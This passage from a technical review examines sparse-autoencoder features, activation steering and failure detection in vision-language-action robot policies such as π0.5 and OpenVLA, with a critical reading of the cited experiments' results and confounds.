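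DiMaS also gave steadier results when Khayatan and colleagues learned one map from all the tasks in a suite than when they learned a separate map for each task. They think a map learned from one task partly captures features of that task instead of speed. The Goal suite, whose tasks range from pushing a plate to turning on a stove, remained the hardest to steer.

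## Finding and editing separate features with sparse autoencoders

To steer a robot's speed or height, a researcher first has to name the quantity and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels. It learns a large set of directions, called features, from the hidden states and represents each state as a sum of a few of them. A researcher still has to work out what each feature means, but an SAE can find features that nobody had thought to probe for.

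### From a hidden state to features and back

The encoder gives every feature a score, a = W_enc·h + b_enc. The SAE keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which leaves a code z with at most k active features. The decoder multiplies each active value by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

ĥ = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + … + zₘ·dₘ + b_dec

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimize the squared error |h − ĥ|², averaged over many recorded states.

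In a toy example, the hidden state h has two coordinates and there are three features: approach, d₁ = (1, 0); grasp, d₂ = (0, 1); and release, d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder scores each feature by its dot product with h, both b terms are zero, and k is 1. If release is active with strength 5, then h = 5·d₃ = (−3, −4). The scores are −3, −4 and 5, so the SAE keeps only release and rebuilds h exactly.

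Three features fit into two dimensions here because only one is active at a time. If approach were also active with strength 3, the state would be (3, 0) + (−3, −4) = (0, −4), and the scores would be 0, −4 and 3.2. The SAE would keep only release, at 3.2, and miss approach entirely. It would rebuild h as (−1.92, −2.56), with a squared error of 5.76. The method assumes that a few features account for each state.

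SAEs for VLAs typically keep 64 or 100 features active, out of a total that ranges from half to eight times the size of the hidden state. Some features never become active, so training includes an extra loss term meant to revive them.

An SAE allows two kinds of edit. Adding α·dᵢ to h increases feature i regardless of its current value. Rescaling zᵢ changes h only if the feature is already active, and the change is larger when the feature is stronger.

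### General and memorised features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA. In most experiments, they averaged the hidden states over all token positions to get one vector for each moment of an episode. They call linear probes an excellent choice when labels exist, and use SAEs to explore what else a model contains. They also warn that a learned direction may not match a single human concept.

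Swann and colleagues therefore checked 120 randomly chosen features by eye, and found that 95 became active at moments that shared a recognisable event or visual state. A recognisable feature can still be specific to a single scene. Feature 1129, at layer 5 of π0.5's backbone, becomes active when the gripper grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, in nearly every LIBERO episode. They call features like this general. They call a feature memorised if it stays active through most of one episode, or of a few episodes in the same scene, and is mostly inactive elsewhere.

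To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand, half of each kind, and fitted a classifier to four measurements: how often the feature switches on per episode, the share of episodes in which it is active (coverage), its average strength, and how long it stays on relative to the episode. For LIBERO, the result was

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89·onsets + 1.80·coverage + 0.52·strength − 0.36·run length)

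They fitted a second classifier in the same way for DROID, and counted features over four layers of π0.5's backbone and five layers of OpenVLA:

| Model and data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied training data leads to more general features. The table supports this only roughly, because the two π0.5 rows come from different classifiers. The OpenVLA row reuses π0.5's LIBERO formula, which uses raw feature strengths that may be scaled differently in the two models. The OpenVLA checkpoint was also fine-tuned for the Spatial suite, while its hidden states come from the Goal suite.

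The formula also misses some general features. A feature with strength 1 and run length 0.1 gets a probability of 0.87 if it switches on twice in every episode, but 0.49 if it switches on once. A feature that marks the end of every task could therefore count as memorised. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features that switch on only at the start or end of an episode fit their scheme badly.

"Memorised" may also be too strong. Most of the tokens in each average are image patches, so the averaged state largely describes the scene. A feature that stays on throughout one episode may represent the look of that table rather than a stored movement. Each SAE on π0.5's backbone has 2,048 features for only 1,693 LIBERO episodes, so it has room for one feature per episode. Swann and colleagues trained SAEs from several random seeds and found much the same top features, which shows that the features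 are not accidents of SAE training, but not whether they come from the policy or the images. Running the same classifier on the vision-language model before any robot training would help distinguish the two.

Steering provides the clearest evidence for the general features. Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is above its target, just before a grasp. When Swann and colleagues added its direction at every token position from the tenth time step onwards, the arm went to the target in each of three LIBERO tasks and hovered there without picking it up. Feature 1902 is active while the arm carries an object, and grows stronger near the destination. Adding its direction made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way.

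Both edits seem to make the policy act as if it were at the wrong stage of the task. General disruption probably doesn't explain this, because the same procedure produced two different behaviours, each matching the label of the edited feature. But Swann and colleagues chose these two features, and they report that many others with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

Those tests were all in simulation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes a later test by the same team on a real DROID robot, in which SAE features of π0.5 steered which object the arm chose when the prompt was empty. This is easier than overriding a request because there was no instruction to counteract.

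### Accurate reconstructions that break the policy

Before editing features, researchers usually check whether the SAE has captured the hidden state. The common check is the share of variance explained, which is 100% when ĥ always equals h. A stricter one replaces h with ĥ at every step of a rollout and counts how often the robot still succeeds. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports both for OpenVLA and π0.5, averaged over the four LIBERO suites:

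| Model and layer | Variance explained | Success, original state | Success, reconstructed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA fails with SAE reconstructions that explain nearly all the variance, while π0.5 is unharmed by less accurate ones, because explained variance doesn't measure how much the policy depends on each direction. Suppose one coordinate encodes lighting and has a variance of 99, and another encodes when to close the gripper and has a variance of 1. An SAE that reproduces the first exactly and replaces the second with its average explains 99% of the variance but loses the information about when to close the gripper. In OpenVLA's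 layer 16, only 3% of the SAE's features ever become active, which suggests that a few high-variance directions account for most of the explained variance there.

A better measure weights each error by its effect on the action. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) does this with

(1/N)·Σₙ (e·gₙ)²

where e = h − ĥ is the error and gₙ is the gradient of the log-probability of the policy's actions at the n-th recorded state. An error perpendicular to every gradient costs nothing, however large it is. Training with this weighting reduced the variance explained but kept the action probabilities closer to their original values.

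OpenVLA is also more sensitive to small errors. It outputs actions as discrete bins, so a small error can change the chosen bin and, in turn, the next camera image. Failed rollouts usually ended with the policy commanding almost no movement. The image then stopped changing, so the policy stayed stalled. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* also reports that OpenVLA succeeds in no rollouts when SAE reconstructions replace its hidden states at any layer but the last. OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values, reached 80% success in that study's tests, which fits this explanation.

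The same study, by Grant, Zhao and Wang, compares SAEs trained on each action position separately with SAEs trained on the average over positions. In both cases the reconstruction replaced the model's own states during the rollout:

| Model | Success with separate positions | Success with averaged positions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
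| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |

For π0.5, the averaged SAE still explained more than 95% of the variance. That figure may not account for the information lost in averaging, because an SAE that receives only an average can score well by reproducing it. If every position in π0.5's action chunk receives the same vector, the model loses most of what distinguishes the start of the movement from its end.

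The study attributes the differences to architecture but doesn't explain why X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA tolerate averaging. X-VLA's improvement is odd, since averaging can only remove information. Perhaps its SAE for separate positions was worse, in which case the table's results reflect differences in SAE quality as well as the effect of averaging.

The effect of averaging also depends on how the reconstruction is put back into the model. Suppose two positions hold 1 and 3, and the SAE reconstructs their average, 2, as 2.1. Replacement puts 2.1 in both positions. A residual write-back adds only the difference, 0.1, to each position, so they become 1.1 and 3.1 and the contrast between them is preserved. With a residual write-back, OpenVLA-OFT no longer collapsed under averaging. The paper makes the same claim for GR00T N1.5 and X-VLA, although neither collapsed under replacement in the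 table above.

A residual write-back is the safer way to edit a robot's activations, but it is a poor test of an SAE because it keeps whatever the SAE failed to capture. The robot may therefore succeed by using information that never passed through the SAE's features.

An SAE can reduce task success even when it encodes positions separately and explains most of the variance. Grant and colleagues also trained SAEs to give neighbouring moments similar codes. These SAEs explained at least 97% of the variance in π0.5, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but success fell in every model tested. The codes for neighbouring moments had become almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.997 instead of 0.86.

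### Removing one feature at a time

Removing a single feature tests whether it controls a separate part of the behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that doing so had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. The paper suggests that several features represent each concept, so the others make up for the missing one. Some of the removed features may also have been irrelevant to the task.

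By contrast, removing some features stopped the robot from working at all. At most depths in π0.5's action expert and GR00T N1.5's motor module, removing the feature lowered the success rate by at least 50 percentage points in at least 40% of feature-task pairs. In OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's expert, fewer than 10% of pairs had a drop that large at almost every layer.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders* examines whether features tied to events such as a grasp or a release matter more than others. To find the events without using the features, the researchers approximated the gripper's path in each rollout with straight lines, choosing the fewest points that kept the lines within a set distance of the path. They grouped these points by camera image, robot state and progress through the task, and kept the groups that occurred in at least half of a task's rollouts. A feature scored highly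 if its activity spiked, stepped up or stepped down near these events.

They compared these features with the most active ones and with random ones. For each, they set the feature's value to zero and changed the hidden state by only the resulting difference, −zᵢ·dᵢ, so reconstruction errors played no part. The table gives average success on LIBERO after removing one feature:

| Model and layer | No edit | Event features | Most active features | Random features |
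|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event features clearly matter more. Their overlap with the most active features is only 5%, so activity alone does not explain their importance. Three features per suite account for nearly all of the loss.

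In π0.5's action expert, by contrast, removing event features did no more damage than removing the most active features. Removing a highly active feature subtracts a long vector from the hidden state, and almost any policy might fail after that. In π0.5's backbone, removing any single feature had little effect. The backbone influences the robot's actions through many layers and token positions, so the action expert can probably get the same information elsewhere.

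None of these results isolates a feature for grasping alone. In both OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, editing features chosen for events in one task lowered success about as much in other tasks. The researchers infer that many of the features contribute to computations shared by all the tasks. A lower success rate also doesn't show whether the edit impaired the robot's grasping, balance of forces, timing or sense of direction.

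### Turning features up and down

Multiplying a feature's value in π0.5's action expert by a factor between 0 and 1 moved success on LIBERO-Long between near zero and normal. Most of the change happened over a narrow range of factors, so this edit would give little gradual control over a real robot.

Some features can also be turned up without making the robot fail. The researchers measured how high the arm lifted a bowl in two LIBERO tasks while scaling six features in each. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 raised the average lift by 6.1 cm in the first task, and another raised it by 7.2 cm in the second. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials of the first task and all 20 of the second. These were the best of the features tested, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller. The feature in the first task came from the random sample, so the event scores were not needed to find it.

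The same study tested a real ALOHA arm, running a fine-tuned π0.5, by instructing it to approach either red or yellow chips. The chips changed places between trials, so the arm couldn't succeed by repeating one path. Suppressing selected features at layer 17 of the action expert weakened instruction-following, leaving the hand farther from the requested chips. Edits at earlier layers had noisier effects, and no edit reliably controlled which colour the arm approached.

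Training an SAE on robot data may not always be necessary. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* cites a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues that used an SAE trained on text to steer the gripper of Magma, another VLA, in simulation. They compared pairs of inputs that differed in the target action, such as opening or closing the gripper, and built a steering direction from the features that changed. Steering shifted the model's choice of action but also activated related features. The success of the text-trained features agrees with Häon and colleagues' finding that many word groupings survive robot training. But using paired inputs again requires researchers to choose the behaviour in advance, and opening or closing a gripper is one of the simplest choices a robot makes.

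### Features with several dimensions

A single direction suits a quantity that is either absent or present to some degree, but many of a robot's quantities are not like this. The position of its hand takes three numbers, and the angle of its wrist returns to its starting value after a full turn.

Suppose a model stores the wrist angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). An SAE might cover the circle with four features, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each active over part of the range. To turn the wrist from 0° to 90°, an experimenter would have to discover that the features at those two angles belong together, then turn one down and the other up. A single feature with two coordinates could represent the whole circle. The length of its code would show whether the wrist angle is present, and the direction would give the angle.

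*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* builds such features, called blocks. Each value zᵢ becomes a short list of b numbers, and each direction dᵢ becomes b directions. The encoder keeps the k blocks whose codes have the largest norms and sets every number in the other blocks to zero. With b = 1 this is an ordinary SAE that allows negative values, so the researchers could train both kinds by the same method on the same data. They used about 52 million hidden states from 45,344 robot episodes, without averaging over tokens.

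Most of the blocks had three dimensions. One in π0.5 follows the x, y and z position of the hand, even though the model receives joint angles rather than the hand's position. Another, in MolmoAct2, combines how far the gripper is open with which side of it an image patch shows. An ordinary SAE gave each side of the gripper its own feature.

For steering, the researchers put two objects at opposite ends of a table, asked for one, and searched for the smallest set of features that would redirect the reach to the other. They then tested the chosen sets on new episodes. In the table, recovery is the share of the full activation-patching effect that the edit reproduced:

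| Where the edit applies | Blocks needed | Recovery | SAE features needed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action-readout token, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The three sites follow the sequence that *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models* found by patching, from the object's name through the layout to the target's location. But comparing the number of blocks with the number of SAE features overstates the case for blocks, because each block contains three numbers. The edit to the object's name changes about 6.5 numbers with blocks and 3.5 with SAE features. The SAE edits change fewer numbers at every site and also work better at the image patches.

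The last row is the most surprising, because a single direction should fail on location. It probably succeeded because this test, like the earlier patching experiments, has only two targets, and one number is enough to choose between them. A test with targets spread over the whole table would be more likely to reveal any advantage of blocks.

The advantage was clearer in full rollouts. The researchers asked the robot to put one object in a basket, and throughout the attempt they edited the hidden state at the object's name to make the robot take a different object. In 60 trials with three pairs of objects, editing blocks made the robot choose the substitute every time and complete the task with it in 56 trials. Editing SAE features made it choose the substitute in 53 trials and complete the task in 45. Both methods used between two and three features on average.

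This is also better evidence of control than most earlier edits provide. The written instruction named a different object, so the edit had to override it, unlike the goal-restoring edits in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. The objects and the basket also changed position in every trial, so an edit that replayed a recorded path would have failed. The edits to image patches and to the represented location have not been tested this way. They changed only the first predicted action chunk, and using them throughout a rollout would require updating them as the arm and the objects move.

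The researchers also used a block in π0.5 to change what a model learns. The block becomes active when a robot recovers from a failed grasp. They used it to find recoveries in the DROID recordings, excluded the matching actions (1.38% of the training tokens) from the training loss, and fine-tuned a new policy on the rest. Then they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the policy took to reopen it. The paper's table gives an average that rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds over 15 trials, but its text gives 1.89 and 14.25 seconds over five. Excluding random actions gave 4.34 seconds, and the best of the other selection methods gave 5.74. In trials without a forced failure, the new policy succeeded 20 times out of 20, compared with 18 for the unmodified one. The researchers made no edits while the robot ran, so the block had identified training data that teaches recovery.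 Whether adding more such data would make a robot recover faster remains untested.

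## Detecting failure and steering toward success

An operator may care more about whether the robot is about to fail than about which features are active. An early warning gives the robot time to stop, back up or ask for help. If the model's hidden states contain a cause of the failure as well as signs of it, editing them might prevent it.

In many of these experiments, elapsed time alone is a good indicator of failure. LIBERO ends an attempt as soon as the robot succeeds, while failed attempts run to the time limit, so the longest attempts are nearly all failures. Knowing the task also helps, because robots fail at some tasks far more often than at others. A detector based on hidden states should do better than one based on either elapsed time or the task.

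### Learning from failed attempts

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained small networks to recognise failure from the last-layer hidden states of OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. That layer produces several vectors at each step, one for each output token or each position in the action chunk. They combine these into a single vector eₜ, for example by averaging them. One version of the detector then adds up a score over time:

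sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here g is a two-layer network and σ maps its output to a number between 0 and 1. The loss at each step is t − sₜ if the attempt failed and sₜ if it succeeded. Training therefore pushes the score up by almost 1 per step in failed attempts and keeps it near 0 in successful ones. Another version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and gives a score between 0 and 1.

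The labels apply to whole attempts, so every step of a failed attempt counts as failing, even before anything has gone wrong. Annotators don't have to mark the moment of failure, but this labelling also rewards the detector for recognising tasks and scenes where the robot usually fails.

The alarm threshold varies over time and lies above the scores that successful attempts normally reach. Gu and colleagues set it using conformal prediction, which guarantees that a new successful attempt triggers a false alarm with probability at most α if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration attempts. An unseen task can violate that condition. On three of the five benchmarks, false alarms were more frequent than α allows.

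The table gives the AUROC of the version that adds up scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Policy and benchmark | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Best other method, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-Long | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
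| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

For π0-FAST and π0 in LIBERO, the best methods other than SAFE compare ten sampled actions at every step, which slows the robot down, while SAFE adds less than a millisecond. Simpler methods measure how close the current hidden state is to those from earlier successful and failed attempts, and need no extra samples. They also beat this version of SAFE on unseen LIBERO tasks, scoring up to 0.85 for π0-FAST and 0.74 for π0. SAFE's scores on unseen tasks vary with which tasks are held out, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points.

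In LIBERO, Gu and colleagues scored all attempts at a task at the time step when the shortest one ended, so that elapsed time would not help distinguish failures from successes. In SimplerEnv and on the real robot, all attempts at a task lasted equally long, but the robot kept running after it had succeeded, so the detector could score well partly by recognising a finished task.

Task identity is harder to rule out as an explanation in LIBERO, where the scores appear to pool three unseen tasks. In one run with π0-FAST, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first time step, when it had little information beyond the task and the starting scene. An operator would still find that useful, but it isn't evidence that the policy internally represented a mistake. The real-robot test does rule out task identity, because each of its 13 tasks had 30 successes and 30 failures, but the AUROC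 on unseen tasks was only 0.64.

The paper also argues that failures from different tasks share a "failure zone" in the hidden states. Its example is π0-FAST in LIBERO, which mostly fails by moving the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. The images from those failures probably look alike, which could explain the shared zone. A plot of the real-robot data showed no such zone.

### Detecting failure without failed attempts

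Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous, so Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use none. One of their two detectors measures how far the last-layer hidden states are from those in the fine-tuning data. For each position s in the action chunk, they compute the mean μₛ and covariance Σₛ of the hidden state over that data. The score for a new observation is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance:

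maxₛ (fₛ − μₛ)ᵀ(Σₛ + λI)⁻¹(fₛ − μₛ)

Here fₛ is the current hidden state and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.25. Ignoring λ, a deviation of 2 in the first gives 2²/4 = 1, while the same deviation in the second gives 2²/0.25 = 16. The distance is therefore larger for changes that were rare in training. Flow-matching noise would also change fₛ, so the method computes fₛ from the same noise every time.

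The other detector ignores hidden states and checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. A chunk contains H actions, but the robot executes only the first R before predicting a new chunk, so the rest of the old chunk overlaps with the start of the new one. The detector compares the gripper positions the two chunks predict for the same moments:

disagreement = average of |old position − new position| / v

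v is the range of positions in the overlapping part of the new chunk, with a minimum value to avoid division by zero. The average is over the overlapping moments and the three spatial axes. Suppose that, along one axis, the old chunk placed the gripper at 3 and then 4 cm, and the new one places it at 1 and then 0 cm. The differences are 2 and 4 cm, v is 1 cm, and the disagreement is 3. If the new chunk covered a range of 6 cm, the same average difference would give 0.5. The detector smooths these values heavily, since a single change of plan can be harmless.

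The combined system raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues tested it on LIBERO-Plus and on six real-robot tasks, with about 80 attempts per policy on each real-robot task. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more failures with fewer false alarms. The real-robot figures are unweighted averages of the published scores for the six tasks.

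| Policy and test | Hidden-state distance | Chunk disagreement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, real robot | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| X-VLA, real robot | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On average, chunk disagreement alone does at least as well as chunk disagreement combined with the hidden states, but the hidden states help in some cases. On a long drawer task, hidden-state distance scored higher than chunk disagreement for both policies, 0.90 to 0.83 for X-VLA and 0.69 to 0.62 for π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues find that hidden-state distance tends to catch more failures when the policy keeps repeating the same unsuccessful action, since successive chunks may then agree. For X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus, adding the hidden states also triggered alarms earlier.

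Task identity can't explain the robot results, because each task is scored separately, but elapsed time might explain part of them. The thresholds are constant, so a longer attempt has more chances to cross one, and the main comparison doesn't include a baseline that uses only elapsed time. On LIBERO-Plus, the hidden-state distance may also respond to the alteration itself, such as a moved camera, even when the robot succeeds despite it.

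Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their system can fail to detect when a robot does not follow its instruction. If the robot reaches smoothly for the wrong object in a familiar scene, its hidden states look normal and its action chunks agree.

### Task progress and the clock

A robot that has stopped making progress will probably fail. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on π0.5 to predict the fraction of a demonstration that remains, τ = 1 − t/T, where t is the current step and T is the demonstration's length. On VLABench, a simulated benchmark, a probe at layer 0 of the backbone reached an R² of 0.95. Probes trained on shuffled labels did much worse, even when they were more flexible.

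But τ measures time, so the probe can learn any sign of how much time has passed in the attempt. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction but kept the same images, the probe's output hardly changed, even though the robot had made no progress on the new task. One word has little influence on a state averaged over hundreds of image patches. A progress probe also works on PaliGemma, which has had no robot training, though less accurately, so much of what the probe predicts can be inferred from the images alone.

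They then trained a probe at layer 10 with extra examples in which they had swapped the instruction, and labelled these τ = 1, meaning no progress. The probe's output stayed near 1 for swapped instructions and fell as usual for the original ones, but its R² on ordinary attempts was only 0.33.

Their failure detector uses the simpler layer-0 probe and compares its reading with the clock:

V = τ_probe − (1 − t/T̄)

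T̄ is the usual duration of the task. If T̄ is 100 steps, 40% of the attempt should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates at that step that 70% remains, V is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the detector raises an alarm if V exceeds its threshold.

In simulation, the researchers added noise, blur, a colour shift or an obstruction to the camera images partway through an attempt. V had an AUROC of 0.85 for whole attempts on unseen tasks, compared with 0.92 for SAFE. V needs no disturbed attempts for training, and for types of disturbance that were not in SAFE's training data, it reached 0.96, compared with 0.89 for SAFE.

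But V includes elapsed time. If the probe always read 0.5, V would still grow with t and rank attempts at the same task by their length. Such a detector could also score well if disturbed attempts last longer, as failures usually do, but the main comparison does not include it. V also depends on the task through T̄. Finally, a blurred image changes the probe's input directly, so the reading may stall because the probe no longer works, even while the robot is advancing.

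The layer-0 probe is also poor at detecting the wrong-object errors that VLA-FAIL can miss. In a VLABench task where the robot must pick a particular fruit, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different fruit in the same scene, and π0.5 still reached for the original one in all ten attempts. A probe whose output doesn't depend on the noun would probably indicate normal progress.

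### Which features raised the alarm

SAFE, VLA-FAIL and the progress detector raise alarms without giving a reason. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) provide reasons by building their detector from named SAE features. They train the SAE on the hidden states of individual tokens and choose names from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They name a feature only if the named fact is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and they check each name again on held-out attempts.

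For each named feature, their monitor, MIND, records whether it is on, how often it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off. A logistic model combines these numbers, z, into a score s = w·z + w₀. The difference from the average successful frame then splits exactly into one term per number:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Suppose "bowl grasped" has a weight of −2 and is usually on in 60% of recent frames. If it is never on in those frames, it adds −2·(0 − 0.6) = 1.2 to the score. A language model turns the largest contributions into a short note, such as "the policy selected closing the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach."

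In LIBERO, with objects displaced to make π0.5 fail more often, a monitor that used the named features had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one that used the full hidden states. It caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3% of the successes. For OpenVLA, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00. On two real-robot tasks, the AUROC was 0.70 and 0.60, and both confidence intervals included chance. The operator had stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, which left few examples of failure to learn from.

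MIND mostly detects failures that have already begun. The median alarm came 10 steps after onset for π0.5 and 17 to 28 steps after onset for OpenVLA, or roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at LIBERO's usual speed.

These short delays show that the detector isn't just tracking elapsed time, which a high AUROC in LIBERO can't show by itself. A rule based only on elapsed time, which raised an alarm once an attempt had outlasted 95% of successful ones, did so 49 to 158 steps after the onset. Task identity alone couldn't give the AUROC of 0.991 for π0.5 either, unless the robot almost always failed at some of the four tasks and almost always succeeded at the others. With another model, LingBot-VLA, Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames, where duration carries no information, and the AUROC was 0.58 on one task and 0.72 on another. Most failures in the first task happened after those frames.

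The explanations are much less reliable than the alarms. When checked against the simulator, the explanations gave the right type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and a third of the π0.5 failures that MIND detected. Most of the model's statements matched MIND's own record, which shows that the model summarised the features accurately, but not that the features explain the failure.

When Ahmed and colleagues forced individual features on in OpenVLA, the arm moved in the named way for 12 of 14 movement concepts, in at least 92% of steps. Other features and random directions had little effect. This shows that these features can move the arm, but not that they caused a particular failure. To test a note that attributes a failure to closing the gripper too early, an experimenter could suppress the closing feature in that attempt and see whether the robot then grasps the bowl, but the paper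 reports no such test.

### Why a warning sign need not be a lever

A hidden state may predict failure because it encodes something that has already gone wrong. Suppose the robot drops a mug and a direction in its hidden state encodes that the mug is on the floor. Removing this direction would keep a failure detector from triggering, but the mug would still be on the floor, and the policy would lose the information it needs to pick the mug up again.

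Steering along a direction that predicts the next movement can still have the wrong effect. Suppose the next movement is u = 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are activations that are always equal in normal operation. A probe on h₂ then predicts u perfectly, but raising h₂ by 1 without changing h₁ lowers u by 1.

Ahmed and colleagues found this kind of reversal in π0.5. Activating the feature that predicts movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Probes trained with labels also pointed slightly against the direction that would increase the movement. Activating a feature that did point the right way raised the share to 100%, but the robot then failed every task attempt.

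Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer with their progress probe by shifting the layer-0 state so that the probe's reading changed by 0.2, as if the robot were further along. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the actions did not come close to those demonstrated at the later point. They tested only one direction, one layer and one size of edit, so a different edit might still work. But if an edit did make the policy represent more progress than it had made, the policy might skip a step. Steering one of Swann and colleagues' features had a similar effect, sending the arm to the destination without the object.

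### Steering with conceptors

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for directions in the model's activations along which successful and failed attempts vary differently. They judge the resulting edit to the activations by whether the robot succeeds more often.

Their tool is the conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of hidden states varies most. Let the rows of X be N hidden states with their mean subtracted. The conceptor C minimizes

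(1/N)·|X − XC|² + α⁻²·|C|²

The first term favours reproducing the states exactly, and the second favours a small C. With R = XᵀX/N, the covariance matrix, setting the derivative to zero gives RC − R + α⁻²C = 0, and therefore

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Miao and colleagues call the operation a soft projection because it shrinks directions with low variance more than those with high variance. It multiplies a direction with variance λ by λ/(λ + α⁻²). If α is 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its length and one with variance 1/9 keeps 10%.

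They fit one conceptor to successful attempts, C⁺, and one to failed attempts, C⁻. To keep what is specific to success, they combine C⁺ with the complement of C⁻, which is I − C⁻:

C_steer = [(C⁺)⁻¹ + (I − C⁻)⁻¹ − I]⁻¹

At one layer of the action expert, they then replace the hidden state h with Mh, where M = (1 − β)I + βC_steer and β is usually 0.1 or 0.3. If C⁺ and C⁻ share the same directions, the formula applies to each direction separately:

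| The direction varies in | C⁺ | C⁻ | C_steer | Share of h kept (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 98% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Failures only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 91% |

The edit shrinks the whole hidden state slightly, but shrinks the directions specific to success least. Because the means have been subtracted, C_steer doesn't encode where the successful states lie on average. Still, plots of the steered states show their average moving towards that of successful attempts.

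### What COAST gains

Miao and colleagues fitted a separate edit for each task from 15 attempts. The table gives average success rates and includes Diffusion Policy, a robot policy that is not a VLA.

| Model and benchmark | No edit | Same edit at every generation step | Separate edit per step | Mean-difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Long | 43% | 76% | 80% | 47% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-Long | 62% | 84% | 84% | 71% |
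| π0.5, MetaWorld | 57% | 81% | 82% | 68% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 57% | 70% | 67% | not reported |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 55% | 55% | 42% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 75% | 71% | 62% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 45% | 46% | 36% |

On a real DROID robot, COAST raised the average success rate of a π0.5 policy across three tasks by 40 percentage points. The policy had no further fine-tuning. With 15 trials per task, the gain is about 18 more successes in 45 trials. This is unlikely to be due to chance, although the trials did not include an edit with random directions as a control.

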